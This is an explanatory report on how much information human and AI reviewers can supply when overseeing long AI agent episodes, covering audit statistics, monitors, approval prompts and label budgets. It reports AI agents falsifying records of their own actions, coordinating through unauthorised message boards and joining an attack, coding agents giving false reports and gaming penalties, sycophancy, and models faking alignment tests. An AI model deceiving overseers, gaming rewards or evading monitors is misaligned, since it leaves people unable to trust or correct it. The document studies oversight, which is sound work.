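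| Share of faults noticed, s | Upper limit after 500 clean audits | Chance that 500 audits find a 1-in-10,000 fault | Audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 30,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.75% | 3.9% | 37,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.5% | 300,000 |

The share of faults that reviewers catch, s, can differ greatly between kinds of fault. If reviewers rely on the agent's account of its work and the agent never mentions deleting backups, s is close to zero for that fault, and reviewers can't conclude from any number of clean audits that it is rare.

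One way to measure s is to plant faults and count how many reviewers catch. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) describes "tampers", in which someone deliberately adds a flaw to a response or an episode. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, s is about 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 0.89. If s is 0.67, 500 clean audits support a limit of 0.9%. But Leike warns that planted flaws are difficult to make natural, and reviewers who catch artificial flaws may still miss flaws that agents introduce on their own.

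Reviewers also raise false alarms. At an error rate of 9.2%, they would report faults in about 46 of 500 sound episodes, and somebody has to review those episodes again before calling the audit clean. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and errs independently, both reviewers will report a real fault only 82% of the time. And when one episode in 10,000 is faulty, only about one in 1,000 first-round alarms is real, which could easily make second reviewers careless.

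The arithmetic also holds only if the audited episodes are a random sample of the episodes that matter. Clean audits of one model show little about its successor, and audits of short tasks show little about long ones.

### Choosing which episodes to review

Reviewers can find more faults per hour if software first picks out the suspicious episodes. The best AI judge in *AgentHorizon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record, rejected 90% of the swapped recordings in the harder part of the test. It also rejected 28% of the valid ones.

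If a judge with these error rates screened 1,000 episodes, 50 of them faulty, it would flag 45 faulty episodes and 268 sound ones. Reviewers who made no mistakes would find those 45 faults in about 74 hours by reading the 313 flagged episodes, while reading all 1,000 would take 236 hours and find all 50. Each review of a flagged episode would be nearly three times as likely to find a fault as a review of a random episode. Ordinary episodes may be easier to screen, because these error rates come from recordings chosen because other models often misjudged them. They could also be harder, because agents may make mistakes that look nothing like a swapped recording.

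Screening of this quality helps only modestly with rare faults. It can multiply the rate of faulty episodes among those reviewed by at most 3.2, the share of faulty episodes flagged (0.90) divided by the share of sound ones flagged (0.28). Five hundred reviews of flagged episodes would catch a 1-in-10,000 fault about 15% of the time, compared with 4.9% without screening. For faults this rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching nearly every fault. A judge that caught only half of the faults but wrongly flagged just 1% of sound episodes would raise the chance to 92%, although it would have to screen about 50,000 episodes to flag 500.

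Selection also makes the overall failure rate harder to estimate, because flagged episodes are not a random sample. In the example, 5 of the 687 unflagged episodes are faulty, and reviewers who read only flagged episodes would miss them. The usual remedy is to also audit a random sample of unflagged episodes. If 300 random audits of a large unflagged group find no failures, the failure rate in that group is probably below 1%.

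Disagreement between reviewers can also help choose which episodes to review again. Sun and colleagues had senior researchers re-examine 373 difficult episodes, mostly ones on which the three student reviewers had disagreed, and found that 18 of the success-or-failure labels were wrong. If the students' errors were independent, all three would have agreed on the wrong verdict for only about one of the 846 unanimous episodes, but selecting by disagreement would miss any mistakes they shared.

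### Reading less of each episode

A reviewer can also save time by reading a summary, but the summary may leave out the fault, a particular risk when the agent wrote it. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI judges that received the agent's full text record and the last five screenshots. The judges wrongly accepted failed episodes much more often than they wrongly rejected successful ones, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. In some of the misjudged episodes, a fault midway through left no trace in the last screenshots or the agent's closing remarks. A person who read only those remarks would miss such a fault too.

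Summaries are safer as an index to the original record. In *LongRCA Bench*, a method called RCTA summarises an episode in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions behind them. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step that people had marked as the error 24.1% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the best existing method tested. Its answer was within five steps of the marked error 37.4% of the time, so a reviewer who read only the chosen step and the five on either side would see the error that often while reading about 7% of an average episode.

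Searching by halving could save even more. Suppose version 1 of a program works and version 500 fails. A programmer can find the change that broke it by testing version 250, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Nine tests are enough, because 2⁹ is 512. The same search works on an episode if a reviewer can look at any point and tell correctly whether the decisive error has already happened.

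Repeatedly halving an episode to find an error is realistic when a simple test can check each saved state, such as whether a backup still exists. It is less realistic for the travel-planning agent, because the plan looks reasonable at the midpoint and the reviewer would search the wrong half. Errors that the agent later repairs can also mislead the reviewer. Unless a test can check the state directly, a reviewer may have to read everything before the midpoint to judge it, in which case the method saves little reading.

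Mistakes also add up. If each of nine checks is wrong 10% of the time, the search ends at the right step only 39% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent opinions at each check raises this to 77% and requires 27 opinions in all, still far fewer than 500.

The published tests of halving used AI models instead of people, and the results are mixed:

| Way of finding the decisive error | GPT-4o, Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *LongRCA Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol, sample of *LongRCA Bench* |
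|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 4.4% | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| One step at a time | 7.9% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| Halving | 6.9% | 3.4% | 15.5% |

The first column covers only the episodes from a hand-designed team of agents, which were longer than the others. We can learn little from these tests about halving under good conditions, because the models could not test a saved state and had to guess from the text which half contained the error. Halving also used about twice as many tokens as reading the log once, because the model read the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on.

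### Reviewing with an AI assistant

AI tools can read a whole episode in minutes, but they miss a lot. In *TRAIL*, the best model of early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55% for locating errors in the research logs and 24% in the longer bug-fixing logs. Three of the eight models could not process the bug-fixing logs. Models from 2026 are better but still uneven. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and swapped recordings) was 80.9% in the harder part and 92.6% in the easier part. Search tools raised its score in the harder part by 12 points but lowered the score of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, by 7 points. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a 195-step recording in which the person had published material nobody had asked for.

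These tools answer some kinds of questions better than others. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a person and the AI chose the same main kind of failure in 35 of 40 cases. But *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found models unreliable at classifying errors in debates between agents. The models sometimes recognised broad categories, but had trouble tracing an error to a particular turn and telling whether a later reply had fixed it.

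Researchers already use such tools to save annotators' time. The episodes in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, too many for people to read in full without guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 read each episode and the correct answer and suggested where the errors might be, then one annotator checked every suggestion against the record. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers received each episode with an AI evaluation that named the kind of error and its location, and they needed about 8 to 12 minutes per episode. Reviewers in *OSReward* and *AgentHorizon* took 14 or 15 minutes, but their tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much time the AI saved.

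Checking each of the AI's suggestions protects reviewers against false alarms, but it does little to catch errors the AI misses. Suppose the AI points out 75% of errors and a careful reviewer working alone finds 80%. If they miss errors independently and the reviewer still reads the rest of the record, together they find 95%. A reviewer who checks only the AI's suggestions finds at most 75%, fewer than the 80% they would find alone.

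It is hard to tell from studies like these whether people over-trust the tool in practice. When reviewers see the AI's answer first and agree with it, the AI may have been right or the reviewers may have deferred to it. A better test would compare them with people working without the tool and include some suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Few such measurements exist for long agent episodes.

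The clearest test of whether an assistant makes people more accurate is older and used short pieces of code. Leike describes taking ChatGPT's answers to coding questions, having people insert bugs into the answers, and training a model to criticise them. The trained critic missed far fewer of these bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. People then read programs, without running them, and judged whether they were correct. Those who had the critic's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

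Another experiment that Leike describes made the work itself easier to check. OpenAI trained one model to write correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and another to write convincing wrong ones, while a smaller model learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the first model was trained only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. However, the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggests letting a model think freely first and then write a separate solution for people to check, which the team had not tried.

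## What records of agents in use show

People who use agents at work give feedback throughout the day, without being paid for it, when they approve or reject commands, interrupt, complain and rate answers. Developers can collect far more of this feedback than of careful annotation, but they have less control over what it means.

Some of the fullest figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops.

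*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something still failed.

The entropy formula gives an upper limit for each kind of decision:

| What the user decides | Objections | Most bits per decision |
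|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a command, if nine in ten are approved | 10% | 0.47 |
| Whether to allow a command in Claude Code | 3% | 0.19 |
| Whether to accept a plan | 39% | 0.96 |
| Whether to interrupt a turn, new users | 5% | 0.29 |
| Whether to interrupt a turn, experienced users | 9% | 0.44 |
| Whether to object to a turn in any way, *SWE-chat* | 50% | 1.00 |

One answer about a plan can therefore carry as much information as five answers about commands.

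### Approving without reading

People's answers give much less information about the target if they approve without reading. To find out how closely people read, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

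Suppose one command in 500 is dangerous, and people reject 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the safe ones. Each answer then carries about 0.0003 bits about whether the command is dangerous, over 600 times less than the 0.19 bits in the table. Danger is rare in this example, so even a perfect reviewer would supply only 0.02 bits per answer, but that is still nearly 70 times as much. (Some rejections probably have nothing to do with danger and carry information about other wishes.)

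The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison agrees that this is better than constant confirmation, but points out that 11% still got through.

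Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people's declining attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same decline and said they sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A developer who used every approval as a reward would therefore reward the agent for some actions that tired users had approved without paying close attention.

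Even an attentive user may lack the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py doesn't show what the script will do. By the data processing inequality, a user who sees only that command can't supply information about the script's code beyond what they already knew.

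### Fewer questions, better timed

Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. They also interrupted more often, so Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

Interrupting an agent can supply more information than approving its work. An interruption shows roughly when the user became dissatisfied, which helps with credit assignment. In a 100-step episode, identifying the step supplies up to 6.6 bits. The user often types a correction as well.

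However, interruptions are ambiguous labels. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Others were that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), that the user had enough help to continue alone (7%), and that the user had changed the requirements (5%). An algorithm that treated every interruption as a failure would often penalise good work. The figures also don't prove that experience makes people better supervisors, because experienced users choose different tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it.

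OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for the Codex agent, based on a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer a prompt for each of the other 720. Instead, a separate model reviewed them and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of the 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

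Those three answers could easily carry more information than the 720. If Codex users behaved like the people in the earlier calculation, 720 answers would carry about 0.22 bits in total about which actions were dangerous. Suppose instead that the user answers only the three questions, that half of such questions concern dangerous actions, and that the user reads carefully enough to be right 90% of the time. The three answers would then carry 1.6 bits.

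The disadvantage of using a model as the reviewer is that the user no longer sees the actions it wrongly allows. In synthetic tests, the model denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. It doesn't review actions inside the restricted environment. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This difference is hard to interpret because the data cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, a model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different tasks.

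Agents can also choose when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. If there are two approaches and the user is equally likely to want either, the answer supplies one bit of information. On complex tasks, Claude asked more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues found that, overall, users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, with questions in only about 3% of turns. The pattern may therefore depend on who the users are and how researchers count questions and interruptions.

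### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find disputes in 20,574 coding sessions, including some from an earlier version of *SWE-chat*. They counted only cases in which the developer visibly pushed back. Of the 16,118 disputes, 38% involved a broken instruction, 27% a misreading of what the developer wanted and 23% a false report by the agent about its own work. Only 18% involved faulty code. (A dispute could belong to several categories.)

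These complaints mostly concern things that unit tests seldom measure. Disputes per turn fell over time, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code because it is easier to reward.

In 91% of disputes, the logs did not show whether anyone had solved the problem. Developers who quietly fix the code themselves leave no complaint, so the absence of complaints is not a reliable sign of success.

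The share of agent-written code that developers keep is another indirect signal. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 59% of it in their saved changes. The figure was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything, but an automatic scanner found that those changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Developers may have kept more code because it was better or because they checked it less, and the security flaws make the second explanation more plausible.

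Nearly all of this feedback concerns short stretches of work. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and one in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The records therefore provide little evidence about how well people supervise million-token episodes. Both sets of public logs also come from volunteers and leave out most private and company work.

Some developers already train on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. In one comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%.

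The model also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring feedback that is less frequent "but also crisper", because users will judge a complete result. That feedback may more closely reflect what users want, but credit assignment will remain a problem.

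### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

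OpenAI's GPT‑4o update involved conversations rather than long agent episodes, but it shows how plentiful feedback can give a model information about the wrong target. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, but the ratings measured whether users liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

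More ratings would not have solved this, because the error was systematic. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 55% of flattering answers and 50% of frank ones. With 10,000 ratings for each kind of answer, the difference is about seven times its standard error, so training could very reliably detect users' preference for flattery.

The same problem affected the decision to release the model. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' few remarks evidently contained information about the target that the ratings lacked. But the remarks were vague, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly included flattery in the hands-on testing, so it was hard to know how to act on them.

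### Reviewing the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

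Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours in total.

The investigators themselves read many messages and parts of many transcripts. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol picked most of these parts, and the investigators chose a few at random. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

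Sol did most of the reading. It searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each finding's importance from 1 to 5. Agents based on Sol then examined the most important findings and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators couldn't check all the analysis either, and had no time to read much of what some searches produced.

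They found that one analysis agent had missed a large amount of data for a draft graph and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the reviewer may have shared their blind spots. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

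The results depended heavily on which questions the investigators thought to ask. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The investigators found examples in follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which found successful falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. That search also missed some, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

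A random sample worked much better for checking whether the record was complete. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts. They traced randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, and when they traced 100 more messages, they found a likely author in the new set for 99. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper limit on the missing share is 4.7%, consistent with METR's estimate that these agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Sol did the tracing, but a message's author is easier to check than an agent's motives.

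The findings on rare behaviour are much less certain. The searches found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but they could have missed stronger cases that happened only a few times. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, and the part of their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that happened after 13 July.

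## When a shared bit budget limits oversight

METR's investigators could read only a small part of the records they had, so they had to choose. A company that runs agents faces a similar choice, because the people who judge episodes for training could also test new models or audit finished work. A simple model of what they can supply is

total bits = (reviewer hours ÷ hours per episode) × labels per episode × bits per label.

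### A budget of 10,000 hours

Five full-time reviewers work about 10,000 hours a year. At two hours per episode, roughly what annotation and checking took in *TRAIL*, they can judge 5,000 episodes. A verdict that is right 80% of the time carries at most 0.278 bits. The year's work therefore supplies at most roughly 1,400 bits about the target, which is also the ceiling for Christiano and colleagues' 700 comparisons of short clips.

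Suppose the company divides the hours like this:

| Use | Hours | Verdicts | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for ability | 4,000 | 2,000 | 556 |
| Training for safe conduct | 3,000 | 1,500 | 417 |
| Testing new models | 1,000 | 500 | 139 |
| Audits of finished work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 278 |

Corrected for the 20% error rate, 500 test verdicts measure a model's success rate to within about 7 percentage points. The audits would supply far fewer than 278 bits if most episodes were sound. If 1% of episodes were faulty, 1,000 verdicts would supply about 12 bits, and about 200 of those verdicts would be false alarms that take another 400 hours to recheck.

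Labeling 20 steps per episode in the same two hours raises the total to 100,000 labels and up to 28,000 bits. This assumes that good and bad steps are equally common, that the quality of one step doesn't predict that of another, and that reviewers' errors are independent. If only 5% of steps are bad, the total falls to about 5,600 bits. If one mistake spoils every later step, even perfect labels show only which step, if any, went wrong first. They then provide at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits per episode, instead of 20. Reviewers would also have to read a million tokens in two hours, which is 25 times ordinary reading speed, so 80% accuracy may be optimistic for both verdicts and step labels.

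### Six assumptions

It is hard to say whether 1,400 bits is a little or a lot. Marklund and colleagues' bound can require millions of bits for a safe objective, while Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with an update of 208 bits. The total limits oversight only to the extent that six assumptions hold:

1. People are the only source of information about the target.
2. Lessons from one episode do not carry over to others.
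3. Reviewers cannot work faster without losing accuracy.
4. Pretraining has not already supplied the information.
5. All bits are equally valuable.
6. Each label serves only one use.

The model also treats reviewers' hours as interchangeable, which they often aren't. The cardiologist in Yin and colleagues' example can't take over a security engineer's reviews.

### Information from elsewhere

Tests and error messages also supply information about whether code works, but information about what the designers want is harder to get. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model labels answers according to written principles. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a later comparison in which AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback, and proposes a reward calculated from token probabilities, without any labels. People still supply the information,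 because they wrote the principles and most of the text the models learned from, but they supply it once, in writing, instead of one verdict at a time.

Written instructions can supply supervisory information much faster than verdicts. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 500-token page of instructions carries about 1,500 bits, more than all 5,000 verdicts combined. As with reviewers' comments, though, many of those bits reflect only the choice of words.

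More computing power can't replace the information people supply. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, considers a program that tries every possible set of labels for a large unlabelled collection. It trains a model on each set and keeps the model that does best on a small collection with correct labels. For n yes-or-no labels there are 2ⁿ sets, so a computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more items. More fundamentally, the data processing inequality implies that the search learns nothing from people beyond the labels in the small collection, however long it runs. Makrehchi concludes that generative models can act as "label amplifiers", which spread a small core of human judgements over much more data.

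*AERO* (2026) measures how faithful this kind of amplification is. It uses a group of reward models and consults a trusted judge mainly on comparisons where the models disagree. When the models agreed, their label matched the trusted judge's in 4,876 of 6,381 cases (76.4%).

### Lessons that carry over

Cao's lower limit on error depends on the assumption that what a model learns from one request doesn't carry over to others, but experiments contradict this assumption for ordinary requests. Asghari and colleagues trained a model on one set of prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers, so the model had learned something from the labels that applied beyond its training prompts.

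How far this holds for long episodes is less certain. A model that learns not to delete backups in one codebase will probably avoid deleting them in another, but it may not apply the lesson to a customer database it reaches through an unfamiliar tool.

The model also learns mistakes in the feedback. Cao argues that once a model has extracted the useful signal from its feedback, further optimisation fits patterns in the feedback itself, such as a preference for flattery. A company therefore can't make up for having only 1,400 bits by training on them for longer, and the model may learn its reviewers' habits.

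### The cost of judging one action

Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI systems that may be very smart and knowledgeable. Buck Shlegeris's *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) argues that the more central case is a system whose actions people could each understand after enough investigation, rather than one whose actions no human could understand, which is where discussions often start. The system takes too many actions for people to investigate them all that thoroughly, so a project has to set a budget per action. This budget determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find.

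Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. A review that used all of the project's resources would probably catch a dangerous action by such a model, but the limited review each episode can get could easily miss it. With 10,000 hours in total, reviewers could spend 36 seconds on each of a million episodes, or 10 hours on each of 1,000.

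He also distinguishes two ways oversight can be too slow. Reviewers may produce too few labels for the money (low throughput), or the labels may arrive too late (high latency). Latency matters when an agent has to wait for approval of a risky action. An agent that works for one hour and then waits two hours for a review is idle two thirds of the time, even if the company can pay for the reviews. Late labels also make training less effective when the model keeps changing.

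If the time spent per action is the problem, an AI assistant helps whenever it lets reviewers judge equally well in less time. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported an early experiment in which people working with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. If an assistant cut the time per episode from two hours to one and raised accuracy from 80% to 90%, the same 10,000 hours would supply about 5,300 bits, nearly four times as many. Reviewer speed is therefore the assumption most likely to change. But Leike's reviewers gained so little from an AI critic that the difference could have been due to chance, so a company would have to measure the improvement before relying on it.

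### Fewer and more careful labels

Shlegeris suggests that if large models learn efficiently from feedback, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. A version of this argument on AI safety forums gives example figures for long tasks. Suppose a model has already had a lot of feedback on short tasks and needs only 1,000 more labels to do well on long ones. A budget of $2 million then allows $2,000 per label, which might pay for ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. That could be enough to review a very long episode well without any special oversight method. However, the argument depends on the figure of 1,000 labels, which is a guess.

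With 10,000 hours, the company could afford exactly 1,000 ten-hour reviews:

| Time per review | Labels | Accuracy | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5,000 | 80% | 1,390 |
| 2 hours | 5,000 | 65% | 330 |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 95% | 714 |

Ten-hour reviews would supply only 1,000 bits even if every verdict were correct. By this count, two-hour reviews supply more information than ten-hour reviews that are 95% accurate, as long as the two-hour reviews are right more than about 72% of the time. The stronger reason to review slowly is that some faults don't show up within two hours, so more two-hour reviews would miss them too.

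Mallen and Belrose tested the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), using short yes-or-no questions about language, science and everyday situations. In an imaginary currency, a correct label cost $1 and a weak label, from a small language model that was often wrong, cost 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

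| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

They describe three budget regimes. With very little money, it is best to buy only weak labels, because the budget can't cover enough correct ones. With a lot of money, it is best to buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture does better than either alone. At $257, nine tenths of the labels should be weak, though they take only about half the money. The weak labels first move the model in roughly the right direction, and the correct ones refine it once more weak labels bring little improvement.

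The capacity formula alone would not predict the switch to correct labels. At any budget, ten weak labels with independent errors carry more bits than one correct label if they are more than about 68% accurate. The best explanation for the switch is that the small model's errors were partly systematic, so additional weak labels mostly repeated them. A company that chose labels by bits per dollar could therefore keep buying cheap ones long after they stopped helping.

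With a $257 budget, selecting questions on which the model was uncertain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Adding two worked examples to each prompt helped by up to 5 points at some budgets, with no extra spending on correct labels. But the prices are invented, and the small model had already trained on 8,000 correct labels, which a company with a new kind of task wouldn't have. The questions were also very different from million-token episodes.

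Mallen and Belrose also give some of the best evidence that pretraining can supply the information before any labels do. On a test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on ten examples. Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most 10 bits, which is too little to teach the model the subjects, so they mainly showed it which task to do.

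GPT-4o-mini had other training that may have made this test especially easy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The general pattern still fits the 208-bit update, though feedback has to supply much more information when the designers want something unusual or haven't yet decided what they want.

### Where the next label should go

A good allocation also accounts for some bits being more useful than others. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies an agent that learns from a fixed set of past data, only some of which has reward labels. Its analysis shows that labels should ideally reduce uncertainty about the situations that the best policy would visit. A label on a situation that a good agent never encounters may carry a full bit but have almost no value for training.

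*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) derives a rule for dividing one labelling budget among many tasks. An AI system gives a cheap estimate for each task, such as the average answer to a survey question, and human labels correct it. A task's difficulty, A, is how much human answers still vary after the AI's predictions have explained as much as they can. Each task has importance w and receives n labels at a price of c each. The total error to minimise is the sum of wA/n over all tasks.

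One more label on a task reduces its error by about wA/n². In the best allocation, this reduction per dollar is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving money to the task with the larger reduction would help. It follows that n should be proportional to

√(wA/c).

A task that is four times as difficult therefore gets twice as many labels, and one that is 100 times as important gets ten times as many. If the company's 1,000 audits covered two equally difficult kinds of work, and errors in one mattered 100 times as much, the rule would assign 909 audits to the more important kind and 91 to the other.

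Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them from the labels as they arrive and gives extra weight to tasks with few labels. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. Difficulty varied tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239, but that changes the ideal number of labels only about threefold, so an equal split isn't far off. When Ye, Lyu and Tao made importance, price and difficulty vary together, errors were up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

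With fewer than about 1,650 labels (24 per question), the equal split was more accurate on the survey, mostly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happen to give the same answer, the question looks easy and the method moves to other questions too soon. This is a serious concern for audits, where the first few episodes nearly always look fine even when the agent has a rare fault.

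The rule also can't be used to divide hours between training and audits, because it requires a common measure of error for both. The company would first have to decide how much it values a better agent compared with better knowledge of how often the agent fails.

### Using a label more than once

A reviewer can't spend the same hour on two episodes, but one label can serve several purposes. If an audit finds that an agent deleted a backup at step 212, the label counts towards the failure rate, and developers can also use it to train the next version or a monitor for such deletions. Reviewers can also answer several questions about each episode they read, as annotators in *AgentRewardBench* did when they answered three. Reading probably takes most of the time, so a separate verdict on safe conduct should add little time. With four unrelated questions per episode and the same accuracy, the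 5,000 reviews would supply up to about 5,600 bits instead of 1,400.

Tests are the exception, because they lose value when developers train on them. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example with a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, meaning one that shares its designers' aims. There is also a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Developers can use it in two ways:

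- They train a model, run the test, discard the model if it fails and start again with another idea. Out of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.
- They reward the model for passing the test during training. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably make that change, and a pass then shows almost nothing. The chance stays at about 10%.

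The first method takes five or six training runs on average, because only 18% of models pass. It also relies on the ideas succeeding or failing independently, since trying another one won't help if they all share a flaw.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general lesson. After a pass, the odds that a model is aligned are

(share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test.

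Training on the test lowers the first factor but may raise the second, particularly early on, before a model's aims have settled and while it is too weak to fake a pass. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be the better choice if it made more than half of all models aligned, even if every model then passed. Whether that happens depends on the test. Training on a test for honesty might make a weak model more honest, but could teach a strong one to lie more convincingly. A company therefore needs to split its label budget, using some labels for training and keeping others strictly for the final test.

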